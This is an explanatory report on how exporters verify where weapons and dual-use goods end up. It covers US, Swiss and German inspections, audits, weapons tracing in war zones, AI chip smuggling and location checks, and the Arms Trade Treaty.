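Annual counts require an inspector to reach the weapons. Several embassy teams told GAO that they could not, either because of fighting or because the partner restricted their access. GAO reported in 2024 that the Defense Department had trouble reaching sites in Ukraine, where the danger was obvious. The department had changed its rules in 2022 to let partners in hostile environments do the inventories themselves and report the results, in addition to any direct checks by American officials.

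This is a sensible concession, but it means the buyer is checking itself. It is most useful when the buyer wants to find its own losses. Ukraine depended on further deliveries, so it had a strong reason to keep its supplier satisfied.

Israel differs because American officials had worked there for decades. *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025) gives the main findings of the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025, DODIG-2026-033). Before the war in Gaza, the Pentagon had records for 69 per cent of the items that required enhanced monitoring, but by November 2024 it had them for 44 per cent. The auditors blamed a shortage of staff and wartime conditions, and concluded that the regional military command and the Pentagon's arms sales agency had not overseen the programme adequately.

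The war does not fully explain the missing records, since nearly a third of the items lacked them before it started. The headline's $13 billion is misleading, because the auditors found that the Pentagon had failed to properly track significant portions of the $13.4 billion in military aid the United States sent after October 2023, not all of it. An item without a record may also still be where it should be. The auditors warned that adversaries could acquire the items and study their technology, but Noury mentions no case of this.

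Between October 2023 and April 2024, officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into its military operations. More staff would not have fully solved this, because inspectors cannot count munitions that have already been fired. The regional command agreed to inspect the embassy's monitoring office during fiscal 2026. That may improve the records, but they will not show what Israel aimed at, because enhanced monitoring does not cover targets.

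### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has set out to sell more arms. President Trump's order of April 2025 restored his 2018 arms transfer policy and called for quicker, more predictable sales. A second order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), issued on 6 February, gave officials 90 days to write clear criteria for enhanced monitoring. It also told the State, Defense and Commerce departments to set up a group to coordinate their end-use checks, and asked for a plan to cut back the "onerous" process buyers go through to get consent to pass weapons on.

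The order presents the monitoring changes as a way to share information and reduce the risk of diversion. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), instead lists the review of the enhanced monitoring criteria among measures against delay and "cumbersome bureaucracy". *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, interprets most of these instructions as a call for less regulation.

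The new criteria are in the Pentagon memorandum of 13 May 2026 that also sets out the storage rules. When a military service assesses the harm from losing control of a weapon, it must now consider whether an adversary could learn critical American military technology from it, whether its encryption could expose American communications, and whether terrorists could use it because it is easy to carry and hide, like a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. A general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank must sign the recommendation. The services must also review each year whether their items still need enhanced monitoring, and the memorandum includes a procedure for moving an item back to routine checks.

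The agency says these changes strengthen the programme. Clearer criteria could well direct scarce inspectors to the weapons that matter most. But requiring a senior officer's signature makes it harder to add a weapon to the list. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the list is growing or shrinking, because reading it requires a Defense Department access card. All three dangers concern weapons that leave the buyer's control, so they do not cover an approved air force dropping a bomb on the wrong target.

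Another change may move some weapons from Golden Sentry to Blue Lantern. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate that the department had cut the list of items available only through government-to-government sales from more than 125 to 87. Companies can now seek licences to sell the items removed from it. Blue Lantern, which checks a small selection of licences, would cover those sales instead of Golden Sentry, which conducts annual counts. This matters only for items that previously had enhanced monitoring, and DiNanno did not say how many there were.

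The *Values in Arms Export Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Patty Murray, would require American personnel to monitor how "countries of concern" use the arms they buy. Officials, Congress or a new oversight board could designate these countries over human rights and the laws of war. American staff would use live video and other data to observe how such a country chose its targets and used the weapons, and to assess the damage and casualties afterwards. Buyers would have to cooperate with investigations and cover the cost through charges on arms sales. The bill has not become law, and many governments would probably refuse to let foreign officials watch them select targets. But it gives an idea of how much access a supplier would need to monitor how its weapons are used as closely as Golden Sentry monitors serial numbers.

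## On-site inspection after delivery, from small arms to computer chips

On 1 July 2012 the Swiss newspaper *Sonntagszeitung* published a photograph of a Swiss-made hand grenade that had apparently turned up in Syria. Switzerland had exported no arms to Syria since its current export law took effect in 1998. Officials traced the grenade to a shipment that its manufacturer, RUAG, sent to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2003, according to SECO's *Federal Council acknowledges inquiries concerning Swiss hand grenades allegedly used in Syria* (2012). Agence France Presse's *Switzerland, UAE Agree Probe into Swiss Grenades in Syria* puts the UAE's purchase at some 225,000 grenades, which the UAE army was not supposed to re-export.

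Switzerland stopped processing licence applications for the UAE, and the two governments investigated together. The Swiss Federal Council's *Swiss hand grenades in Syria* (2012) reports their finding that in 2004, eight years before the photograph, the UAE had given some of the grenades to Jordan to help it fight terrorism, and that from Jordan they evidently reached Syria. Swiss certificates did not explicitly forbid gifts and loans until 2006, so the UAE may have thought it was allowed to give the grenades to a friendly army.

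Switzerland gave itself the right to inspect exported weapons in 2006, after the UAE passed Swiss howitzers to Morocco. *Post-shipment control measures* (Varisco, Brockmann and Robin, 2020) found that Swiss officials were sceptical of inspections and put the inspection clause into end-user certificates without using it. Swiss ammunition sold to Qatar appeared in Libya in 2011, and Swiss grenades appeared a year later. The government clarified the legal basis for inspections and made its first visit, to the UAE, in 2012. New sales to the UAE then required an inspection clause and the signature of a high-level authority.

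Inspections might not have caught the transfer of the grenades, though. Switzerland exempts ammunition from inspection because armies use it up, and they use up grenades too. An inspector in 2005 would have had trouble telling whether a missing grenade had been given to Jordan or thrown by a recruit in training.

### What Swiss inspectors found

SECO, the economic affairs office that runs the visits, chooses destinations with a risk matrix that covers past diversion, armed conflict, human rights and the danger that the buyer will use the weapons against civilians. It inspects only state bodies, such as armies, police forces and intelligence services. It aims for five to ten visits a year, and in 2020 it had one full-time post for them.

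By the end of 2024 Switzerland had made 65 inspections in 40 countries, according to SECO's *Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial im Jahr 2024* (2025). In May 2026 Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* put the total at about 70 in 42 countries. In 2024 SECO approved 1,914 export applications and made six inspections. One inspection can cover several deliveries, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but most deliveries are clearly never inspected.

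As of 2020, Swiss inspectors had rarely met a refusal. Some visits have gone badly, however:

- **Lebanon.** Inspectors could verify only nine of 40 rifles and sub-machine guns that Switzerland had exported in 2016. They did not learn whether the other 31 had gone to someone else or whether Lebanon was just keeping them out of sight. Switzerland halted arms exports to the country, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland halts arms exports to Lebanon due to missing weapons* reports. Earlier visits, in 2013 and 2015, had found no problems.
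- **India.** In November 2023 India showed the inspectors a small proportion of the weapons in person and others by video call. One call failed because the internet connection was too weak. SECO rated the result "unsatisfactory", though it had no evidence that India had passed anything on, according to The Swiss Times' *India shows Swiss inspectors weapons mainly by video* (2024).
- **Jordan.** In February 2025 inspectors verified slightly more than a third of the weapons. Jordan did not let them see certain others, and of some there was "no trace", according to Swissinfo's *Jordan rebuffs Swiss arms control inspectors*.

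The public knows about the Indian and Jordanian visits because the Swiss broadcaster SRF requested SECO's reports under the transparency law. Other visits may have gone just as badly without anyone requesting the reports, so these cases do not show how often visits fail.

Switzerland's response to India and Jordan was much milder than its response to Lebanon. SECO says in its reports that it will take the results into account when it assesses the risk of future sales. That threat matters only if the buyer wants to order again, and the Swiss statistics for 2024 show no arms deliveries to either country. SECO did inspect India again that year.

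Swiss visits may now become rarer, because the right to inspect depends on the buyer's declaration against re-export, and the amended War Materiel Act no longer obliges the government to demand one as a rule. Three of the six visits in 2024 were to Malta, Croatia and Cyprus. Giving up visits like those would probably do little harm, but giving up visits to countries like Jordan would do more.

### Germany's checks on small arms

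Germany began to consider inspections in 2013. It then emerged that German G36 assault rifles had reached unauthorised users in Mexico, and others had already turned up in Libya. In July 2015 the German federal government announced selective checks on certain weapons exported to "third countries", meaning those outside the EU and NATO, apart from a few close partners such as Japan (Bundesregierung, 2015). The checks would apply only to future deliveries.

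The pilot phase began in May 2017 with a visit to India. Varisco and colleagues report that inspectors had made nine visits by the time the pandemic interrupted the programme in 2020. The other eight were to the UAE, South Korea, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, Jordan, Trinidad and Tobago, and Oman. The government had planned to evaluate the pilot in 2019 but had not agreed on or published the findings by December 2020.

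Two officials from the export control agency and a German diplomat usually arrive two or three years after delivery. They read the serial number of every weapon, or of a sample if there are too many, and sometimes have a few taken apart. The planning, visit and follow-up together take about nine months on average.

In 2025 inspectors went to Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil, according to the government's report to the Bundestag. The report gives the number of visits since 2017 only as a "Vielzahl" (a large number) and does not include the inspectors' findings. The penalty it describes is stricter than the Swiss practice. A country that breaks its promise, or refuses an inspection it agreed to, normally gets no more weapons of war from Germany until it fixes the problem.

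The government says it has made few visits because it is reluctant to sell small arms to third countries at all, which leaves few deliveries to inspect. That is reasonable, but the checks cover only small arms, light weapons and a few other types of firearm, such as pistols and sniper rifles, although German law would allow them for any military equipment. In 2025 Germany licensed roughly €21 million of small arms and light weapons for third countries, out of about €4.6 billion in arms exports to them. Even with the other firearms included, the inspections leave out nearly all of this trade by value. It makes sense to start with rifles because they are easier to smuggle than tanks, but tanks can also be diverted.

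Another weakness is that inspectors announce their visits months ahead, which would give an army time to recover rifles it had lent to a militia. The army could not easily substitute other rifles, because the serial numbers would not match. Announced visits are therefore better at detecting sales and permanent losses than loans.

*Das Völkerrecht nach dem Export deutscher Kriegswaffen* (Kriener 2025), a paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, calls on Germany to check how buyers use its weapons and whether that use complies with international law. Neither the Swiss nor the German inspections cover this.

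Exporters could also lose sales if inspections were stricter. South Africa changed its inspection rules after some buyers refused to accept them and its defence firms lobbied for a change. Czechia uses inspections to approve sales that it would otherwise refuse, which gives buyers a reason to accept them. It carries out up to ten inspections a year, equivalent to a little under 1 per cent of the applications it receives, and stops exports to buyers that turn its inspectors away.

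### The American attempt to visit every fast computer

Switzerland and Germany pick a few deliveries to inspect. In 1997 the US Congress tried to have officials inspect every delivery of high-performance computers. These computers can simulate nuclear explosions, and Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70 had recently obtained some from the American company Silicon Graphics.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998 required a post-shipment visit for each computer exported to any of about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, if it was rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated this rating from the machine's design. Exporters also had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping such a machine, so that officials could object.

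China agreed to some visits in 1998, but on terms that left it in control. A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox described the terms in 1999. China treated American requests as non-binding. One of its own ministries would carry out any check, and American officials could attend if invited. China also ruled out checks on any computer that had been in the country for more than six months. A buyer could therefore keep a computer at a university for six months and then move it to a weapons laboratory without risking a check.

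The threshold also went out of date quickly, because the speed of ordinary processors was doubling about every two years. A level that only powerful machines reached in 1997 soon covered office computers. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer that the US government restricted as a weapon. The president could raise the threshold, but at first only after giving Congress 180 days' notice, while machines kept getting faster. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

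If the limit had stayed at its original level, officials would have had to inspect desktop computers in thousands of ordinary offices. A weapons laboratory could meanwhile have linked many machines that were each below the limit. The same problems could arise with any AI rule that uses a fixed amount of computing power to decide which chips or models need checking. Somebody has to keep updating the number, and each update exempts some machines that were considered dangerous a few years earlier.

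### How the Commerce Department checks dual-use goods now

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The bureau's export control officers, who are posted to American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 per cent of the checks.

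That is more than four times as many checks as the State Department starts under Blue Lantern, and far more than Switzerland or Germany makes. The number is still small compared with the roughly 30,500 licence applications the bureau processed in calendar 2025, and many dual-use exports need no licence at all. The bureau's enforcement budget rose by $44 million for fiscal 2026, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau began to hire more agents and overseas officers. The bureau has asked for another $215 million for fiscal 2027, which would more than double the enforcement team.

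More officers will help only if they check the right things. When GAO examined the department's checks on licences for countries of concern in 2004, it found that officials often did not check whether the buyer was keeping to the conditions, and often lacked the technical training to do so. Some buyers did not know what the conditions were. An officer can confirm that a machine tool is in the right factory without being able to tell whether it is making car parts or missile parts.

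When officers cannot confirm that a foreign company is genuine, the department can put it on the Unverified List. The company can still buy American goods, but exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it. For goods that need no licence, the company must first sign a statement about the end use and agree to cooperate with checks. It can get off the list by letting the department complete a check.

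This works badly if the company is willing but its government will not let American officers in. In October 2022 the department adopted a policy with fixed periods for such cases:

1. The department asks for a check. If the foreign government prevents it for 60 days, the department begins the process of putting the company on the Unverified List.
2. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, the department begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters then need a licence for most or all American goods, and officials usually refuse it.

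The policy punishes companies for their government's actions, which may be unfair to honest companies. But it gives them a reason to lobby their government to allow checks, and the department doesn't have to prove diversion. In December 2022 the department moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia had blocked checks. Around the same time, it removed about two dozen Chinese parties from the Unverified List after China allowed checks it had been delaying. This suggests that the deadlines had some effect in China, where companies wanted to keep buying, but none in Russia, which was at war and already under heavy sanctions.

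A list also covers only the companies named on it, and an owner can set up another company. In September 2025 the department extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Within two months, during trade talks with China, it suspended that rule until November 2026.

### Smuggled AI chips

Advanced AI chips are an obvious target for smugglers because they are small and expensive, and because the United States restricts their sale to China. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for some of them case by case.

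The largest case so far concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China unlawfully. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the servers went through front companies in Southeast Asia. These are allegations. The sum is for servers, so it cannot be converted precisely into a number of chips.

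Other cases are smaller, but still large compared with those in rifle inspections. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China. The following month the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case where they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's more advanced H100 and H200 chips.

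Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers took to China in 2024. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The width of that range mostly reflects how little exporters know about where chips go after delivery.

Inspection visits are poorly suited to the chip trade. A front company may exist for only a few months, and the servers may be in another country by the time an officer arrives at its address. If they are still there, the officer has to check that they contain the right chips, and they could still be moved after the visit.

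### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Some researchers and legislators therefore want a way to verify chips' locations over the internet. The simplest approach is to check a chip's satellite position or internet address, but its owner can fake both. A method based on the speed of light is harder to fool.

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip must be within 100 × *t* kilometres of the server.

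Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a trusted server in Singapore. If the chip's reply to a message from the server arrives within five milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A chip's owner can add delay to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

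The method gives only a maximum distance. Cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay, so a chip may appear much further away than it is, and the check cannot reliably show which side of a nearby border it is on. The check also fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in a device near the server. A chip without an internet connection will not reply, and the exporter would then have to decide whether it was smuggled or just unplugged, much as Swiss inspectors had to decide how to interpret the 31 missing guns in Lebanon.

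The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced chips. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to impose this requirement. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it.

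Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has objected to hardware controls of this kind. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that a backdoor or "kill switch" in a chip would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. The worry about trust is realistic. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for tracking. The worry about hackers is a stronger argument against remote shut-off than against a location check, which does not need to be able to stop the chip. Any added function can have flaws, but a signed reply to a random number is a fairly modest one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The software could help honest data centres find lost chips, but smugglers presumably would not install it,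 so it would do little for enforcement unless it became compulsory.

Even a compulsory check that worked perfectly would show only where the chip is. Exporters would have to infer who holds it from records of who runs the data centre there. The check would not show who is renting the chip over the network or what it is computing. A chip in the right building in Malaysia would reply in the same five milliseconds whether it was training a medical model for a local hospital or a targeting system for a foreign army.

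## Tracing weapons recovered in war zones

Swiss officials carried out what investigators call a trace when they worked out which buyer the grenade in Syria had come from. Unlike an inspection, a trace starts with a weapon in the wrong hands and tries to find out who let it go. *A Case For Tracing*, by the British organisation Conflict Armament Research, reports that the group has documented more than 600,000 weapons, cartridges and related items in 28 conflict areas since 2011.

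### How a trace works

1. Investigators photograph the weapon and all its marks, and record where local forces recovered it.
2. They send the photographs and the serial number to the government of the country that made the weapon, or to the manufacturer, and ask who first received it.
3. If the records name a buyer, they put the same question to that buyer. They go on until they reach someone who cannot or will not account for the weapon.

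The last lawful holder is then the most likely source of the diversion, though it may have lost the weapon to thieves or in battle. The exact point at which a weapon left the legal trade is "often elusive" (Small Arms Survey, 2009).

Most trace requests get no answer. Conflict Armament Research sent 3,087 between 2015 and 2019 and received 1,238 formal replies, or 40 per cent, although seven European states answered more than 95 per cent of the requests they received. A government that secretly passed weapons on has a reason not to reply, so the unanswered requests may well involve more diversions than the answered ones.

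Lost records are another common problem. In 30 per cent of attempted traces, the holder had discarded the records or said they had expired, or the company or state that kept them no longer existed. Under an international agreement on tracing small arms, states should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for 20. Of 2,578 recovered weapons with a known date of manufacture, 64 per cent were more than 30 years old. A rifle made in 1980 may still work, but the factory that made it could have thrown away its records in 2010.

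A trace also needs a mark unique to one weapon. Traffickers sometimes grind or paint over marks, but an intact mark may not be enough if many weapons share it. Yugoslavia made more than 200,000 M79 anti-tank rockets and marked each production batch with a lot number. After it broke up, several successor states inherited rockets from the same lots. Investigators later found M79 rockets in Iraq and Syria and asked these successor states about them. Slovenia recognised eight of the lot numbers and said it had sent its rockets to Slovakia for destruction in 2005. Slovakia confirmed that a Slovak company had disposed of them all.

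The rockets in Iraq and Syria could have come from another state's share of the same lots, or Slovakia's account could have been wrong. To tell which, investigators would have needed a serial number for each rocket and a list of the serial numbers of the rockets that the Slovak company destroyed. Loose rifle cartridges are even harder to trace because most have no lot number.

### The weapons of Islamic State

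The M79 case comes from Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), a study of 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition that local forces had taken from the group. Investigators worked along the front lines in Iraq from July 2014 to November 2017. In Syria they reached only the Kurdish-held north-east, and border restrictions forced them to stop in September 2015.

China and Russia together made more than half of the weapons and ammunition. Former Warsaw Pact countries that now belong to the European Union, chiefly Romania, Hungary and Bulgaria, made more than 30 per cent of the weapons and about 20 per cent of the ammunition. The United States made only 2 per cent of the weapons, although Islamic State's propaganda often featured captured American rifles. The true share may be higher, because fighters prize these rifles and the investigators suspected that some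 had changed hands again before they got there.

The country that made a weapon is often not the one that lost it. Of 67 replies about weapons, 42 named the Iraqi government as the original buyer, and another 171 weapons had the mark of an Iraqi arsenal. At least 12 per cent of the weapons therefore came from Iraqi stocks, and Islamic State presumably captured most of these in battle.

Investigators also found that the United States and Saudi Arabia had bought Soviet-style weapons and ammunition from EU countries in Eastern Europe on end-use certificates that barred retransfer without the exporter's consent. They then supplied the goods without that consent, apparently to Syrian opposition groups, and Islamic State ended up with some of them. For instance, Bulgaria confirmed that it had exported a batch of 73-millimetre rockets to the Saudi defence ministry in December 2014. Investigators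 found rockets from this batch in Ramadi, Fallujah, Mosul and Tal Afar.

Some American transfers broke no promise, because at least one EU country had sold the United States large quantities of weapons on import certificates, which contained no clause against retransfer. Investigators could establish a breach only where they had both the weapon and the wording of the certificate.

### One missile from Bulgaria to Ramadi

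The fastest diversion in the study involved an anti-tank missile of a type called the 9M111MB-1. Investigators recorded serial number 286 on its tube.

- **12 December 2015:** Bulgaria exported it to the US Army through Kiesler Police Supply, a company in Indiana. The army's certificate named the United States as the end user.
- **9 February 2016:** Iraqi police recovered the tube from Islamic State in Ramadi.
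- **18 February 2016:** Investigators photographed it in Iraq and later asked Bulgaria and the United States about it. Bulgaria replied, but the United States had not done so by the time the study came out.
- **21 December 2016:** Jaysh al-Nasr, a Syrian opposition group, published a photograph of its fighters with a missile of the same type. It had the same lot number and the serial number 365.

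The missile reached Islamic State within 59 days of leaving Bulgaria. The documents cover the first step of this journey and the missile's recovery, but nothing in between. The similar serial numbers are strong circumstantial evidence that both missiles went through the same supply chain to Syria, but they do not show whether Islamic State captured this missile, bought it or acquired it when another group joined it. The investigators also could not rule out direct supply from Jordanian or Turkish territory.

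Conflict Armament Research reported its findings to the exporting states. They agreed that the United States had diverted the arms in every case where its end-user certificate forbade retransfer. EU rules require them to consider a buyer's record of keeping promises not to retransfer arms before they approve further exports. But Bulgaria and Romania rely on the United States for their defence, and would find it hard to refuse an American order because of a small number of diverted rockets.

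### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Investigators in Ukraine use the same method when they take apart the remains of Russian missiles and drones and record the marks on the chips inside. In August 2022 the British think tank RUSI reported at least 450 foreign components in 27 weapons, according to Shephard Media's *Russian weapons riddled with Western electronic components, RUSI finds*. By 30 September 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence's public database, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, had listed 6,107 foreign components in 208 weapons. The increase mostly reflects four more years of collecting wreckage, so it does not mean that Russia's imports have grown.

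Conflict Armament Research has documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine. It analysed them with the export control specialist Hayes (2025) in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*. More recent counts cover individual weapons. Shumlianskyi (2026), in *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, lists the components in two new jet-powered models from Russia's Geran series, which began as a copy of Iran's Shahed drone. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* covers the navigation system of the Iskander ballistic missile.

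| Weapon | Parts counted | US makers | European makers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-4, shot down August 2026 | 98 foreign parts | 78% | 4% | Shumlianskyi |
| Geran-5, brought down September 2026 | 115 foreign parts | 70% | 6% | Shumlianskyi |
| Iskander navigation system, 2026 | Identified parts | 78% | 6% | B4Ukraine |
| Russian missiles and drones, February 2022 to April 2025 | All parts, including Russian and unidentified ones | 33% | – | Hayes |

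The American share looks much smaller in the last row mainly because that row's total includes Russian and unidentified parts. The Iskander percentages could come from a sample of as few as 32 parts, so a few chips could change them noticeably.

"American" here refers to the brand. Many American firms design their chips but have them made abroad, and some of the chips are counterfeits. Hayes found no evidence that any of the manufacturers had sold missile or drone parts directly to Russia since the invasion, or had known about the military use before the sale.

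The production dates of parts help show whether Russia is using up pre-war stock. In March 2023, Conflict Armament Research found parts made after the February 2022 invasion for the first time. The time between production and use has since become short. Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, told American officials that Shahed drones used in late March 2026 contained American parts made in late 2025.

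Russia has replaced some foreign parts, especially in missiles. About 36 per cent of the components in a sample of its missiles were Russian, compared with 7 per cent in its drones. In one Kh-69 cruise missile, built between April and June 2024, Russian firms had made 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021 but 90 per cent of those dated 2023. That looks like rapid substitution, though some of the difference may arise because foreign chips pass through several middlemen and take longer to arrive, so the newest parts in any missile are more likely to be Russian.

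### How the parts get to Russia, and what governments did about it

Most diversion happens after the manufacturer sells the chips to a distributor, often through legitimate channels. The distributor, or one of its customers, then sells them to an intermediary in a country with weak enforcement. Chinese firms also build complete flight computers containing Western chips for the Russian factory that makes the Geran drones.

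The wreckage helped governments decide what to control. The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan now share a Common High Priority List of 50 types of goods, ranging from integrated circuits to bearings and machine tools, including ordinary commercial parts that export controls had long treated as harmless. Governments have also increased scrutiny of the routes these goods take. In January 2025 Britain named 15 high-risk countries, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, where exporters must check their customers more carefully, according to The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline*.

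*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) uses trade statistics to show that Russia's imports of the goods on the list fell by more than half in value. Direct exports from the countries that imposed the controls almost disappeared, and China now supplies about 75 per cent of the imports. Hong Kong took over most of the trade in processors and some other chips that the countries imposing controls had lost, which could mean that Western chips still reach Russia by that route. In 2025 Russia paid China roughly four times the price that China's other customers paid for listed goods. Across all suppliers, Russia's average premium was below 50 per cent for most of the war.

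Wreckage cannot show how many drones Russia was unable to build for lack of chips. Anyone who looked only at wreckage would probably have concluded that the controls had failed, because the recovered drones are still full of Western chips. Trade data can pick up the effect of the controls, although they miss goods that smugglers never declare.

Traces can also close off individual suppliers. In July 2026 Vlasiuk said that Ukraine had given partner governments hundreds of serial numbers from recovered parts. A manufacturer may be able to use a serial number to look up which distributor bought that particular item, whereas a type number shows only that Russia has obtained one of its products. According to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026), one Dutch company's components disappeared from Shahed drones as a result of this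 work. Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones* reports that Russia switched to parts from China and Taiwan. Russia therefore lost a supplier, but the trace did not stop the drones.

Russia can do little to keep this evidence from investigators. In November 2026 its security service restricted the disclosure of data on foreign components in Russian weapons, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026). The restriction may silence Russian engineers and officials, but Russia keeps firing the weapons into Ukraine, where investigators can recover them. Lebanon and Jordan, by contrast, could decide which rifles Swiss inspectors saw.

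### Why recoveries do not give a diversion rate

Suppose that one country has exported 100,000 rifles and another 5,000, and investigators in a war zone recover 50 from the first country and 25 from the second. The first country has the higher count, but the investigators have found only 0.05 per cent of its rifles, compared with 0.5 per cent of the second country's. These percentages are not diversion rates, because nobody knows how many other rifles are still in the hands of fighters or in places that investigators cannot reach. Comparing the percentages could also be misleading if the second country's rifles went mostly to a front line that investigators visited often.

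Conflict Armament Research's *Publications* page summarises a 2025 study of weapons seized from jihadist groups in the central Sahel, which found that at least one-fifth had come from the stocks of eight African states. The figure is a share of the weapons seized, but it is easy to misread as a share of the states' stocks.

Tracing a recovered weapon also happens too late to prevent the diversion it reveals. Even in the fastest case in the Islamic State study, the missile reached the group before anyone outside the supply chain could have noticed the diversion. A trace is more useful for stopping the next shipment, if the same supplier is still in business and the exporting government is willing to act.

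## The Arms Trade Treaty's rules on diversion

The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in December 2014, sets out what an exporting state must do before it licenses a sale and after it learns that weapons have been diverted. The treaty covers tanks, armoured vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Most of its rules on diversion direct governments to consider the problem, cooperate and respond, but leave each government to decide how.

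### What the treaty requires and what it leaves optional

"Shall" marks a binding duty in the treaty, but qualifications such as "where appropriate" weaken many of these duties. The table follows the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015), as presented to Parliament.

| Stage | What a state must do | What the treaty leaves optional |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter, before the sale | Assess the risk of diversion and consider ways to reduce it (Article 11) | Examining the parties, demanding certificates or assurances, refusing the export |
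| Importer, before the sale | Take measures to ensure that the exporter gets relevant information on request, subject to national law (Article 8) | Supplying end-use or end-user documents as part of that information |
| All states involved in the transfer | Cooperate and exchange information, under national law and "where appropriate and feasible" (Article 11) | Sharing details of corruption, brokers and smuggling routes |
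| Exporter, after the licence | Keep records of licences or exports for at least ten years (Article 12) | Reassessing the licence if new information arrives (Article 7) |
| Any party that detects a diversion | Take "appropriate measures" (Article 11) | Warning other states, examining the shipment, investigating |

The treaty does not require states to inspect weapons after delivery. Two governments could agree on inspections as one of the joint programmes that Article 11 mentions, but Switzerland and Germany carry out their inspections under national policy. A state must respond to a diversion only after it "detects" one, and it will detect few if it never checks for them.

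The treaty also does not explicitly oblige a state to refuse an export because diversion is likely. The duties to refuse are in Articles 6 and 7. Article 6 forbids exports that would break a UN arms embargo, or that the state knows would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Article 7 requires refusal where there is an "overriding risk" of other harms, such as serious violations of humanitarian law. An official who expects a buyer to pass rifles to a militia that murders civilians should refuse the licence. If the official expects the buyer to resell them to a peaceful neighbour without permission, the treaty probably allows either decision.

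Article 11 also leaves a gap because it applies only to the weapons themselves. Articles 6 and 7 extend to ammunition, and to parts supplied in a form that allows someone to assemble a weapon. A government therefore has a treaty duty to respond to the diversion of a mortar, but not of mortar shells.

### The United States, Russia and China

The treaty had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on that year's conference. Another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. The United States is one of these, but in July 2019 it notified the UN that it did not intend to become a party. Russia has never signed. China joined in 2020 and attended the 2026 conference.

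China's position has changed a good deal. In 2008, the UN General Assembly voted to set up a working group on a possible treaty. China and Russia were among 19 states that abstained, and only the United States voted against, according to *Arms Trade Treaty*, a history by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

Membership in the treaty is a poor guide to how closely a state monitors its exports. The United States is not a party, yet it makes far more checks after delivery than Switzerland or Germany, which both are. But the United States and Russia, two of the largest arms exporters, have no duty under the treaty to assess the risk of diversion, report their exports or answer members' questions, because neither is a party.

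### The closed forum on diversion cases

Since 2022, parties and signatories have been able to discuss real cases in private at the Diversion Information Exchange Forum. They can bring in an outside expert to help present a case, unless another party objects. The agenda and papers are confidential by default, so that officials can name brokers and smuggling routes without making the information public.

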